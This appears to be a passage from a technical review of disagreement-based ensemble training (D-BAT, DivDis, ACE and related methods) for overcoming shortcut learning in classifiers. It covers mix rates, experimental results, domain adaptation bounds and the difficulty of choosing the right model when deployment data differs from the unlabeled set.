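| Unlabeled and test images | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's favorite always wrong, ResNet18's right half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
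| ResNet18's favorite always wrong, MLP's right half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The paper uses the symbol ⊥ inconsistently. In its tables, ⊥ marks a labeling that is always wrong, but one sentence in the main text uses it for the labeling that is right half the time. The appendix and the discussion of the results support the assignment shown here, which also fits with D-BAT performing best at a mix rate of 1.

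The mix rate explains the reversal, because the first model learns the labeling its network learns most readily. When the first model is certain and always wrong on a two-class task, the disagreement penalty equals the ordinary classification loss with the correct label. The second MLP in the first row therefore trained almost as if the 24,000 images had been correctly labeled. The second ResNet18 was trained to disagree with a first model that was right on half of the same images.

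The 89.2% may overstate how well the MLP would do on ordinary photographs, because the labeling it learns most readily was also wrong on every test image.

Repeating the experiment with a vision transformer instead of the MLP gave a milder result. The transformer scored 76.4% on the set suited to it and 68.1% on the other, while ResNet18 scored 58.1% and 79.0%. In the original experiment, when Benoit and colleagues gradually changed one unlabeled set into the other, the advantage shifted steadily from the MLP to ResNet18.

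They compare the construction to an adversarial attack because they chose the images to make a particular network fail. They did not run the experiment with DivDis, and ordinary data may rarely produce such a clean reversal. But the same mechanism can operate without an attacker. A new network may learn a different shortcut first, and an unlabeled set that exposed the old network's shortcut may contain too few conflicts, or the wrong proportion of them, for the new shortcut.

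## Can the right shift be guessed, inferred or manufactured?

Several methods reduce how much disagreement training requires users to know about the shift in advance, but none removes that requirement. ACE needs a minimum mix rate instead of an exact one. Other approaches generate the unlabeled images or use none, but they still need realistic test inputs to choose the settings or the final model. A user could also collect unlabeled inputs from many sources or wait for the first inputs from deployment, but there is little direct evidence about either option.

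### Assuming a minimum mix rate

Daniels and colleagues published ACE in September 2025. With two heads and two classes, each training step works as follows:

1. Both heads learn from the labeled examples with the ordinary classification loss.
2. For every unlabeled input in the batch, ACE computes the probability that the first head answers 0 and the second answers 1, which is p₁(0)·p₂(1). It also computes the probability of the opposite pair, p₁(1)·p₂(0).
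3. The user has set a minimum mix rate, half of which applies to each pair of answers. In a batch of N inputs, ACE selects the k inputs most likely to receive each pair, where k is N times half the minimum, rounded down.
4. ACE treats the selected pairs as if they were correct labels. For an input selected for the pair (0, 1), the loss is −log p₁(0) − log p₂(1). Inputs that it does not select add nothing to the loss.

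The heads therefore become more confident where they already disagree most, and they can still agree elsewhere. The minimum starts at zero and rises to its full value over several passes through the data.

Suppose the unlabeled set has 1,000 inputs and the user assumes a minimum mix rate of 0.1. ACE then pushes the heads to disagree on 100 inputs. If the real mix rate is 0.04, the features conflict on only 40 inputs, so at least 60 of the disagreements are false. If the real rate is 0.5, all 100 disagreements can be genuine, but the other 400 conflicts have no direct effect on training.

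Each kind of conflict must also be common enough on its own. In the CelebA faces, with hair color as the label and gender as the spurious feature, dark-haired women outnumber blond men by 49 to 1. If 1,000 photographs contained 98 dark-haired women and two blond men, the real rate of conflict would be exactly 0.1, but an equal split between the two kinds would still force at least 48 false disagreements. Daniels and colleagues therefore use a second version for unbalanced data, which selects the most likely disagreements of either kind. Each version did better on the data it was meant for, so a user also needs some idea of how balanced the conflicts are.

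Small batches make even a correct minimum unreliable. The image experiments used batches of 64 unlabeled inputs, so a minimum of 0.1 selects three inputs for each pair. If the real rate is also 0.1 and the conflicts are balanced, about 37% of batches contain fewer than three conflicts of a given kind. With a minimum below about 0.03, the number of selected inputs rounds down to zero. These figures follow from the published settings but are not in the paper.

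### What the proof establishes

Daniels and colleagues call a disagreement loss proper if the true features reach its lowest possible value. ACE's loss cannot fall below zero. Suppose one head has learned the intended feature and the other the spurious one, both with complete certainty. If the unlabeled set has at least k conflicts of each kind, those conflicts fill the top k places, every selected answer has probability 1, and the loss is zero. If it has fewer, ACE must select an input on which the features do not give that pair of answers, and the loss is above zero. The loss is therefore proper exactly when each kind of conflict occurs at least as often as the assumed minimum rate. The proof considers the whole unlabeled set at once, not in batches.

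D-BAT is proper only at a mix rate of 1, because any input on which the true features agree adds to its penalty. DivDis is proper only when the features are statistically independent. For two classes, this means that the mix rate equals

P(C = 0)·P(S = 1) + P(C = 1)·P(S = 0)

where C is the intended feature and S the spurious one. The result is 0.5 when either feature is balanced. When the classes are unbalanced, it can be quite different. In the CelebA data with a real mix rate of 0.75, the formula also gives 0.75, so DivDis is suited to a set that a simple rule of "aim for one half" would reject.

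A proper loss doesn't guarantee that training finds the true features, because other solutions can have the same loss. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary ERM training passes the same test trivially. In the earlier watermark example, a pair with one head using the background and the other using the watermark would also reach zero loss, since the watermark matches the animal throughout the unlabeled set.

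ACE also rewards confident answers, which might help to break such ties. This reward pushes decision boundaries away from regions where inputs are dense, and Daniels and colleagues assume that sparse regions separate human concepts. But a watermark that is either present or absent would satisfy that assumption at least as well as an animal's shape.

### Five mix rates on six datasets

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on points in a plane, both kinds of dominoes, Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. In MultiNLI the label is whether the second sentence contradicts the first, and the spurious feature is the presence of words such as "not". In all six training sets, the spurious feature was completely correlated with the label. They tested mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and ran ACE with assumed minimums of 0.1 and 0.5. They used test labels to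 match each head to a feature, then computed a score that combined accuracy on the intended and spurious features.

With an assumed minimum of 0.1, ACE beat every other method at a real rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the real rate rose. With a minimum of 0.5, it did best at real rates of 0.5 and above and poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as Benoit and colleagues had found on fewer datasets. Raising the assumed minimum gradually during training substantially improved ACE's results at low real rates when the minimum was 0.5, so the schedule offers some protection against guessing too high.

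The newer sweep, by Daniels and colleagues, apparently shows how each loss performs at different rates when the unlabeled set matches the test set, so it does not test a mismatch with deployment. They varied the rate in their "target distribution", which by their definition supplies the unlabeled inputs and is also where they measure error, and they describe no separate test set with a fixed rate. Benoit and colleagues, by contrast, kept the rate at 0.5 in the test images while changing it in the unlabeled ones.

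If the test rate did change, the scores at different rates are also hard to compare. When the two features conflict on an input, two identical ERM heads can match only one of them. If the heads classify all other inputs correctly, their average accuracy over the two features is 1 − r/2, where r is the mix rate. A perfect method could therefore improve on ERM by only 5 points at a rate of 0.1, and by 50 points at a rate of 1. This calculation is not in the paper.

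### A safe guess gained little on Waterbirds

Daniels and colleagues also used the ordinary version of Waterbirds, whose training set has some birds on the "wrong" background. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, minimum 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
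| ACE, minimum 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| ERM | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

The better ACE setting and DivDis differ by 3.2 points on the worst group, well within DivDis's spread. ACE has a clear advantage only in learning the background as a separate concept.

The two ACE settings differ by 17 points on the worst group, a much larger gap than the one between ACE's better setting and DivDis. The features conflict on about half of the Waterbirds target images, so the minimum of 0.5 was almost exactly right. The more cautious minimum of 0.1 was also correct, and the proof covers it, but it gained only 2.8 points over ERM, with a spread of more than 10. ACE formally needs only a minimum, but on this dataset it worked well only when that minimum was close to the real rate.

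D-BAT's result probably reflects its tuning more than its loss. Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% average accuracy on Waterbirds with a penalty weight of 0.0001, which they chose using labeled validation images. Daniels and colleagues chose settings without target labels, so they used a weight of 0.15, 1,500 times as large. When they gave one model bird labels and the other background labels, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy rose to 50.3%.

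### Inferring the rate from the loss

The proof suggests a way to estimate the rate without labels. The heads can keep the validation loss low as long as the assumed minimum does not exceed the real rate. Once it does, ACE forces false disagreements and the loss should rise. In the example with 1,000 inputs, this would happen at 0.04.

Daniels and colleagues trained ACE with many combinations of total minimum and smallest group minimum on four image datasets. The validation loss was a very strong signal of the real mix rate on the dominoes and a moderately strong one on Waterbirds and CelebA. Their rule picks the highest minimum whose validation loss is in roughly the lowest 20%. They call this threshold ad hoc because they chose it after looking at the real mix rates and the test accuracies. The rule also requires many training runs, and they leave testing the threshold on other datasets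 and models to future work.

The procedure could fail if the heads can distinguish unlabeled inputs from labeled ones. If every unlabeled photograph had the blue tint from the earlier example, a head could use the tint to disagree on as many photographs as ACE required. The loss would stay low at any required rate of disagreement, so the inferred rate would be much too high. Even a correct estimate describes only the unlabeled set, so it gives no information about a shortcut that first fails in deployment.

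ACE's validation loss can also be used to choose when to stop training and which settings to keep. It correlated almost perfectly with test accuracy, while for DivDis and D-BAT the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate. This is an advantage when no target labels are available, though the evidence again comes from tests on the target distribution.

The paper lists ACE as patent pending. Aligned AI, the company where two of its authors work, partly funded the research.

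### Generating images with new combinations

If nobody can collect photos of cows on sand, an image generator might produce them. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, tested this idea with diffusion models, which create images by removing noise in steps, starting from random noise. They trained each generator only on images in which all the features were completely correlated and then trained ensembles to disagree on 3,000 images it generated.

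The generator produced useful new combinations, such as shapes in colors they never had in training, only if training stopped at the right time. Early on, many images had new combinations but did not resemble the data. Later, the generator reproduced the training images almost perfectly and rarely combined features in new ways. The useful period between these stages varied a great deal. The main experiments used generators trained for 100 passes through a set of colored shapes, and for 800 and 1,200 passes through two sets of faces.

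Scimeca and colleagues tried five disagreement losses, including an adaptation of DivDis's, on ensembles of 100 networks. Without disagreement training, all 100 networks relied on the shortcut, which was color for the shapes, ethnicity for the UTKFace photographs and pale skin for CelebA. The table shows how many of the 100 relied mainly on another feature after disagreement training.

| Dataset | Best loss, real images | Best loss, generated images | DivDis's loss, real images | DivDis's loss, generated images |
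|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored shapes | 16 | 11 | 14 | 6 |
| UTKFace | 38 | 23 | 6 | 2 |
| CelebA | 14 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In every experiment with generated images, at least 77 of the 100 members still relied on the shortcut. Scimeca and colleagues' conclusion that generated images are sufficient to remove this dependence is therefore true of only some members. A minority may be enough if someone can identify the right member. However, training for disagreement also lowered the members' average accuracy on images where the shortcut still worked. With the loss that changed the most members, average accuracy fell from 92% to 82% on UTKFace and from 86% to 65% on CelebA.

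Scimeca and colleagues also used real images with the shortcut broken to set the weight of each disagreement loss, and they used a classifier trained on every combination to measure how often the shape generator produced new ones. They suggest that a user could instead find the stopping point by looking for high diversity with little loss of accuracy, which would not require real examples of the missing combinations. They did not test whether the weight could also be set without such examples.

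A generator might separate the watermark from the camel even if nobody had thought of the watermark, an advantage over data collected to break one known shortcut. But nothing directs the generator toward the combinations that deployment will contain. The tests covered two to four features that the experimenters had already labeled, so they don't show how often a generator breaks a correlation that nobody is looking for.

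As described earlier, Pagliardini and colleagues tried altering training inputs until two models disagreed. This failed for deep networks because tiny, meaningless changes were usually enough to cause disagreement. A diffusion model avoids part of this problem because it learns what realistic images look like.

### Making models different without an unlabeled set

The ImageNet method of Rubinstein and colleagues, mentioned earlier, needs no separate unlabeled set. It multiplies the disagreement penalty on each training image by

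(the ensemble's loss on that image) / (the average loss in the batch)²

An image with twice the average loss has a weight of 1 when the average is 2, and a weight of 4 when the average has fallen to 0.5. The models therefore disagree mainly on difficult images, and more strongly once they have learned the task.

The method assumes that the difficult images contain useful conflicts between cues. If the cues are perfectly correlated in the training set, no image contains such a conflict. Disagreement on a blurred photograph of a cow on grass would only make one model mislabel it. Strong disagreement can also reduce accuracy. The version that best recognized corrupted photographs was only 1% accurate on ordinary ImageNet images.

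A different approach compares how models respond to small changes in the input. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) uses each model's input gradient, which shows how much its top score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The penalty sums the dot products between the gradients of every pair of models at the training points, so it falls as the models become sensitive to different changes. The models still give the same answers on the training examples, but their answers should diverge as inputs move further away.

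They tested this on collages of four small images, each of which predicts the training label. Lee and colleagues later used the same kind of collage. The table compares the percentages for the best member on each image with the four-head DivDis results from the previous section.

| Image | 32 ordinary models | 8 gradient-diverse models | 96 gradient-diverse models | DivDis, 4 heads and an unlabeled set | Upper bound |
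|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7 | 97.3 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| House number | 50.0 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Clothing | 51.2 | 59.6 | 71.7 | 66.1 | 77.4 |
| Photograph | 50.1 | 55.8 | 61.7 | 53.4 | 68.7 |

With 96 models, the method achieved 63% of the possible improvement over chance on the photographs, compared with 18% for DivDis. (Both shares are calculated from the table.) The method used no inputs on which the features conflicted. The comparison is uneven because 96 models have many more chances than four heads, but it shows that a well-designed unlabeled set is not the only way to reach features that ordinary training ignores.

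The improvements on natural data were smaller. On photographs of six activities, where the training set linked each activity to a type of place, the accuracy of the best of 64 models rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. On PACS, a collection of paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches, Teney and colleagues trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, holding out each style in turn. The best model's average accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

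Those figures assume a perfect choice of model. Teney and colleagues say this explicitly and argue that the labels alone cannot identify the right feature, so the missing information has to be supplied during model selection. For selecting the best of 96 models when it leads by 10 percentage points, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives about 1,650 labels for randomly sampled examples from the target distribution. The method needs no unlabeled set during training, but it requires more information afterwards.

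Teney and colleagues tested selection under a mismatch by choosing the model that did best on PACS paintings and using it to detect horses and people in VLCS, a separate set of images. Its area under the detection curve was 79.7, compared with 74.6 for the best of 64 models trained without the penalty. Labels from one new domain helped to choose a model for another, but this is a single pair of domains, and both tasks depend on recognizing the shapes of similar objects.

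Pagliardini and colleagues had less success with the gradient method when they trained two heads on dominoes made of two handwritten digits. The heads either both failed to learn one of the features particularly well, or remained accurate but improved only slightly on the harder feature. They suggest that models can have orthogonal gradients in many ways and still use the same information, and that more heads might help. They also object that Teney and colleagues' natural-image models share a fixed pretrained network, so no head can recover a feature that this network has discarded.

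A follow-up by Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), *Predicting is not Understanding*, added a second penalty to keep the models sensitive to variation found in real data. This addresses meaningless differences between models, but it cannot identify which of several meaningful features the labels were supposed to track.

### Collecting from many sources

Someone who cannot predict the shift could collect unlabeled inputs from as many hospitals, cameras or regions as possible. *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to do this. It counts a new environment as familiar if that environment's distribution is a mixture of the training environments' distributions. More diverse training environments make this more likely, while extra samples from the same environments may not help. The paper analyzes ordinary training data, but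 the same reasoning applies to the range of environments an unlabeled set covers.

Coverage can conflict with what disagreement losses reward. As an example that is not from any of the papers, suppose a user pools ten equally large sources. Each source makes a different shortcut random, while the other nine shortcuts still match the intended feature. Every shortcut fails somewhere in the pool, but each one conflicts with the intended feature on only 5% of the inputs. Any two shortcuts conflict with each other on 10%, because they fail in different sources.

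All three methods can then favor the wrong pair:

- If D-BAT's first model has learned one shortcut, a second model that learns another shortcut can disagree with it twice as often as one that learns the intended feature.
- For DivDis, two shortcuts have lower mutual information than a shortcut and the intended feature.
- With balanced classes and an assumed minimum of 0.1, ACE's loss can reach zero for two shortcuts but not for a pair that includes the intended feature. The procedure for inferring the rate would also tend to choose 0.1, since that is the highest minimum with a low loss.

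Training might still find the intended feature if the network learns it easily, and a larger ensemble might include a model that uses it. But pooling sources does not solve the problem by itself. Training a separate pair on each source and comparing all the resulting models may work better, but it requires more training and more labels for selection.

### Does training on one kind of outlier help with another?

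Research on detecting unfamiliar inputs provides indirect evidence on whether collecting a broad unlabeled set helps. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors on a large auxiliary set of outliers and found that this made them significantly better at detecting kinds of anomalies they had not seen. This suggests that an unlabeled set could help even when it differs from deployment. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that such training has limits, particularly when normal data is very diverse or the anomalies are subtle.

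Pagliardini and colleagues tested something similar with D-BAT. They trained four models to classify five of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and to disagree on images from the other five. On images from CIFAR-100, a different collection with 100 categories, most of the ensemble's top probabilities were below 0.7, while an ordinary ensemble often gave probabilities above 0.9. Training the models to disagree on one set of unfamiliar objects therefore also lowered the ensemble's confidence on another set of small photographs. D-BAT's accuracy on the familiar categories was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensemble.

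Rubinstein and colleagues got more mixed results on ImageNet. They used D-BAT's loss to train an ensemble to disagree on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions, and then used its disagreement to detect other kinds of images. A detection score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | iNaturalist (new categories) | OpenImages (new categories) | Slightly corrupted ImageNet photographs |
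|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a single model | 0.958 | 0.909 | 0.615 |
| Confidence of an ordinary ensemble with varied settings | 0.969 | 0.923 | 0.642 |
| Disagreement after training on ImageNet-R | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.599 |

Disagreement training helped a little with new categories, but an ordinary ensemble did almost as well. On slight corruptions, which leave the object recognizable, disagreement training did worse than a single model.

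*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect such uneven transfer. The paper examined the internal features of four ImageNet networks. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated a known outlier set from ImageNet improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions differed from one outlier set to another. Those chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a set of new object categories, made one network worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist images.

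Li and colleagues conclude that a detector cannot reliably determine which differences matter unless someone specifies the outliers in advance. Disagreement training has a closely related problem, since its unlabeled set determines which differences between models count. The problems differ, though, because a detector only has to flag an unfamiliar input, while a classifier has to label it correctly. An ensemble could therefore learn to give less confident predictions under a new shift without containing a member that labels the shifted inputs correctly.

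### Waiting for deployment inputs

The most direct way to get a matched unlabeled set is to deploy the system, collect its first inputs and retrain. D-BAT's results on Camelyon17 suggest that this could raise accuracy by about four points, though that figure is uncertain. The same inputs, once labeled, could also be used for head selection.

Disagreement could also help decide when to retrain. The test described earlier from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* could flag a shift in the new inputs without their labels. Its loss pushes a classifier away from the existing model's answer without favoring any of the others.

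Retraining cannot protect inputs that arrive before it, and the first inputs may not contain the rare conflicts that matter. If a shortcut fails on 1% of deployment inputs, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure but contains only three on average. ACE's minimum would have to be 0.01 or lower, and at that setting the balanced version selects no inputs from a batch of 64. A user would need larger batches and far more data, and would have to repeat the process whenever deployment changed.

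## What do the guarantees say when deployment differs from the unlabeled set?

D-BAT's error bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the unlabeled set, and DivDis's label bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the extra labels. Extending either bound to a different deployment distribution adds a term for how much the two distributions differ, and nobody can estimate that term without inputs from deployment. The theorem about D-BAT with two features and ACE's proof, both described earlier, also concern losses on the unlabeled set. Stronger guarantees exist, but they also need inputs from deployment, and some let the classifier refuse to answer.

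### D-BAT's bound, line by line

Pagliardini and colleagues derived D-BAT from a bound on the first model's error. Let U be the distribution of the unlabeled set, and let dis_U(a, b) be the share of inputs from U on which models a and b give different answers. If the loss simply counts wrong answers, their argument is

err_U(h₁) = dis_U(h₁, h\*) ≤ max dis_U(h₁, g) ≈ dis_U(h₁, h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the two trained models and the maximum is over every model g that fits the training data as well as possible.

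1. The first model's error on U is its disagreement with the correct labels, which are unknown.
2. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some ideal model h\* is optimal on both the training data and U. If h\* makes no mistakes on U, it can stand in for the correct labels.
3. Because h\* fits the training data, it is one of the models in the maximum, so the maximum cannot be smaller than the first model's error.
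4. The disagreement between h₁ and the trained h₂ serves as an estimate of the maximum.

Every term after the first is also measured on U, so the argument does not mention any other distribution.

The argument assumes that the best available model makes no mistakes on U and that training finds the model that disagrees most with the first. If the best model does make mistakes on U, its error rate has to be added to the bound. The search for the model that disagrees most is approximate, and if training misses it, the estimate is too low, so the first model may be worse than it appears.

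Even when both premises hold, the bound can be loose. In the earlier batch of four photographs, two were conflicts. Any model that fits the labels must agree with the background classifier on the other two, so the maximum disagreement is 50%, which equals the background classifier's error. But if all the unlabeled photographs had a blue tint, a model could fit the labels and disagree with the background classifier on every one, and the bound would be 100%.

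The bound is also about the first model, while users hope the second is better. A calculation not in the paper gives a modest guarantee for the pair. If there are two classes and the models disagree on every conflict, exactly one is right each time, so the better model is wrong on at most half of the conflicts. This guarantee does not carry over to deployment. In the watermark example, the two models disagreed on every unlabeled input, but both could score 50% in deployment by sometimes making the same mistake.

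### Adding a term for the difference

Domain adaptation theory, which studies classifiers trained on one distribution and used on another, has a standard way to add the missing step. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, defined the discrepancy between two distributions. With D for the deployment distribution and errors counted as before, it is

disc(U, D) = max | dis_U(a, b) − dis_D(a, b) |, over all pairs of models a and b in the class considered.

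It measures how much the disagreement between any two models can change from one distribution to the other. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, used a closely related measure. Suppose h\* is in the class and is right in deployment too. The first model's deployment error is then dis_D(h₁, h\*), which exceeds dis_U(h₁, h\*) by at most the discrepancy. Combining this with D-BAT's bound gives

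err_D(h₁) ≤ max dis_U(h₁, g) + disc(U, D)

Pagliardini and colleagues do not take this step. They point out that their maximum is tighter than the standard discrepancy because it includes only models that fit the training data.

If no single model is right on both distributions, the general bound of Mansour and colleagues has two more terms. One is the lowest error any model in the class can achieve in deployment, and the other is the disagreement between the best models for the two distributions.

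The watermark example shows how large the discrepancy can be. Suppose the only candidate models are the ones that use the animal, the background or the watermark. The animal and watermark models always agree on the unlabeled set but disagree on half of deployment, so the discrepancy is 50%. The watermark model makes no errors on the unlabeled set, and the bound therefore allows it an error of 50% in deployment, which is what it gets. If the class contains every possible rule based on these three features, the discrepancy rises to 75%. (These figures are not from the papers.)

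Mansour and colleagues proved that unlabeled samples are enough to estimate the discrepancy if the class of models is not too complex. But the estimate needs samples from both distributions. Anyone with a sample of deployment inputs could use it as the unlabeled set and would no longer need the discrepancy.

### Counting how common each kind of input is

A density ratio gives another way to extend the bound. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in deployment as in the unlabeled set, each mistake can become at most k times as common:

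err_D(h) ≤ k · err_U(h)

The next table, which is also not from the papers, applies this to a kind of input that makes up half of deployment. It gives the highest possible deployment error when the error on the unlabeled distribution is 1% or 0%.

| Share of the unlabeled set | Ratio | Highest deployment error if the error on U is 1% | If it is 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1% | 0% |
| 10% | 5 | 5% | 0% |
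| 1% | 50 | 50% | 0% |
| Absent | No limit | 50.5% | 50% |

In the third row, the model could be wrong on every input of the rare kind and right on everything else. In the last row, the unlabeled set gives no information about half of deployment, so the model could be wrong on all of that half however well it does on the unlabeled set.

The 0% column is hard to rely on because a finite sample cannot show that the error is exactly zero. If a person labels 300 random inputs from the unlabeled set and finds no mistakes, the true error could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. With a ratio of 50, the error in deployment could then be as high as about 50%.

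D-BAT's own bound usually starts much higher than 1%. In an earlier example, conflicts made up 20% of the unlabeled set and 60% of deployment. If the unlabeled photographs show nothing else unfamiliar, the first model's error on them is at most 20%, and multiplying by the ratio of 3 raises this limit to 60% in deployment. A background classifier would reach that limit. A perfect animal classifier would make no errors on either set, but a user cannot tell from the bound which of the two they have.

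*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) adds a separate term for the part of the target distribution that lies outside the labeled distribution, and its algorithm assumes that this part is small. Importance weighting, a common remedy for distribution shift, gives more weight to labeled examples that are more common in the target distribution. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that the resulting estimates vary a great deal between samples and that the method cannot be applied to target inputs that the labeled data does not cover.

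### Limits that apply to every algorithm

A better algorithm cannot remove these extra terms without further assumptions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, considered a learner with labeled training data and unlabeled inputs from the target distribution itself, which corresponds to the matched case. They examined three assumptions:

- Each input has the same probability of each label in both distributions. This is the covariate shift assumption.
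- The two distributions of inputs are close, by a measure like the discrepancy.
- Some model in a known, simple class has low error on both distributions.

They proved that the first assumption plus only one of the others is not enough for any algorithm that has no labels from the target distribution.

Cows and camels show why it matters how close the unlabeled set is to deployment. An algorithm receives the same training labels and unlabeled photographs whether the label depends on the animal or the background, so if it labels a cow on sand correctly in one case, it is wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two cases, on photographs where animal and background conflict, add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

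Close input distributions alone don't guarantee low error on the target either. In one of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, the inputs are points on a line and the classifiers are cutoffs. Training points labeled 0 alternate with target points labeled 1, so closely that any two cutoffs disagree almost equally often on both distributions. Each distribution also has a cutoff that classifies it perfectly, but the best cutoff for the training points is wrong on nearly all the target points. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a related theorem in which the input distributions are close and covariate shift holds, but the learner's error still exceeds one half with high probability.

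D-BAT assumes that there is an ideal model that is optimal on both distributions. This resembles the third assumption, but without the restriction to a simple class. D-BAT's premises therefore cannot guarantee a good classifier without target labels, even when the unlabeled set matches deployment. Disagreement training avoids the impossibility results because head selection uses target labels. If those labels also come from the wrong distribution, the results apply again.

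More unlabeled data and other ways of using it have limits too:

- Ben-David and colleagues describe pairs of tasks that look the same to the learner, where reweighting the training examples greatly improves the result on one task and makes it much worse on the other.
- Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that the required samples can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. They also found settings where most of the sample can be unlabeled target inputs, so such inputs can provably help.
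- *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, includes an impossibility result for inputs missing from the labeled distribution. Making two sets of inputs look alike cannot create labels where the labeled data has no information. This also limits the proposal by Daniels and colleagues to make the network's internal representations of the two sets more similar.

These are worst-case results, and real tasks may be easier. They show that the training method gives no guarantee without an assumption about the particular shift.

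### Choosing a head with the wrong labels

Lee and colleagues' guarantee for DivDis, given earlier, is that picking the best of N heads takes m = 2(log 2N − log δ)/Δ² random labels. With two heads whose error rates differ by 0.3 (Δ = 0.3), picking the better one with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes 98 labels.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over random samples is likely to be from the true average. If every head's measured error is within Δ/2 of its true error, the best head still comes first. The inequality bounds the probability that one head's measured error is further off, and adding these bounds for all N heads gives the formula.

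Most of the experiments used active querying with 16 labels, which the formula does not cover. For 16 random labels and two heads, the formula would guarantee the right choice with 95% confidence only if one head led the other by at least 74 percentage points.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows that active selection can still work well in practice. Suppose two heads disagree on half of the inputs and the better one is right on 80% of those, which makes its accuracy 0.3 higher overall. If 16 of the disagreements were drawn at random and labeled, the better head would be right on most of them more than 99% of the time. But DivDis picks the strongest disagreements, so the calculation applies only if those are typical of the rest.

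Both procedures find the head that does better on the distribution the labels came from. Suppose one head uses the background and the other recognizes the animal with 85% accuracy on every background. Images whose background conflicts with the animal make up 10% of the unlabeled set and 60% of deployment.

| Head | Accuracy on the unlabeled set | Accuracy in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the background | 90% | 40% |
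| Uses the animal | 85% | 85% |

The background head leads by 5 points on the unlabeled set. By the formula, about 3,500 random labels from that set are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a user will choose the background head, and more labels make this mistake more likely. Labeling the inputs where the heads disagree does not help, because the background head is right on most of those too. If the animal head's errors are unrelated to the background, the two heads disagree on 22% of the unlabeled inputs, and the background head is right on 61% of those. Just 44 random labels from deployment would be enough to choose the animal head.

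A change in the mix rate, which does not affect a perfect animal classifier, can cause this reversal when the classifier is imperfect, even without a new shortcut. Under the assumptions of the discrepancy bound above, a head's lead is guaranteed to hold in deployment only if it is more than twice the discrepancy, because one head's error can rise by as much as the discrepancy while the other's falls by the same amount.

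### Bounding error with a model trained to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) later turned the idea behind D-BAT's bound into a usable error estimate in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. Given an existing classifier and unlabeled inputs from the test distribution, they train a second model, the critic, to agree with the classifier on the training distribution and disagree with it on the test inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is the critic's rate of disagreement with the classifier on the test inputs minus its rate on the training distribution.

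If the critic gave the correct labels, the classifier's test error would equal its training-distribution error plus this discrepancy. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the trained critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error is then at most

training-distribution error + measured discrepancy + √[ (n_S + 4n_T) · log(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T) ]

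where n_S and n_T are the numbers of training-distribution and test inputs used for the measurements. With 10,000 of each and δ = 0.01, the last term adds about 3.4 percentage points. With only 68 test inputs, as in some of their experiments, it adds at least 18.

This makes explicit what D-BAT's derivation left as an approximation. The assumption is still demanding because, as Rosenfeld and Garg note, it is equivalent to the bound itself apart from the sampling terms. They argue that it is reasonable because the correct labels were not chosen to make the classifier fail, so a critic trained to do so should usually find a larger discrepancy. They restrict critics to linear functions of the classifier's learned features or of its outputs, which stops the bound from always reaching 100%.

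They tested it on 11 image datasets and compared it with methods that estimate error without a guarantee. These are the results for classifiers trained without domain-adversarial methods:

| Method | Average distance from the true error | How often the true error stayed within the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Critic using all features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic using the classifier's outputs | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
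| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30.0% |

The drawback is that the estimate is pessimistic. The critic that used only outputs was also less reliable for domain-adversarial classifiers, which learn features that make training and test inputs hard to tell apart. Its bound held only 75% of the time for these classifiers. Rosenfeld and Garg expected this, because such training makes it harder for a critic to disagree with the classifier on test inputs but not on training inputs.

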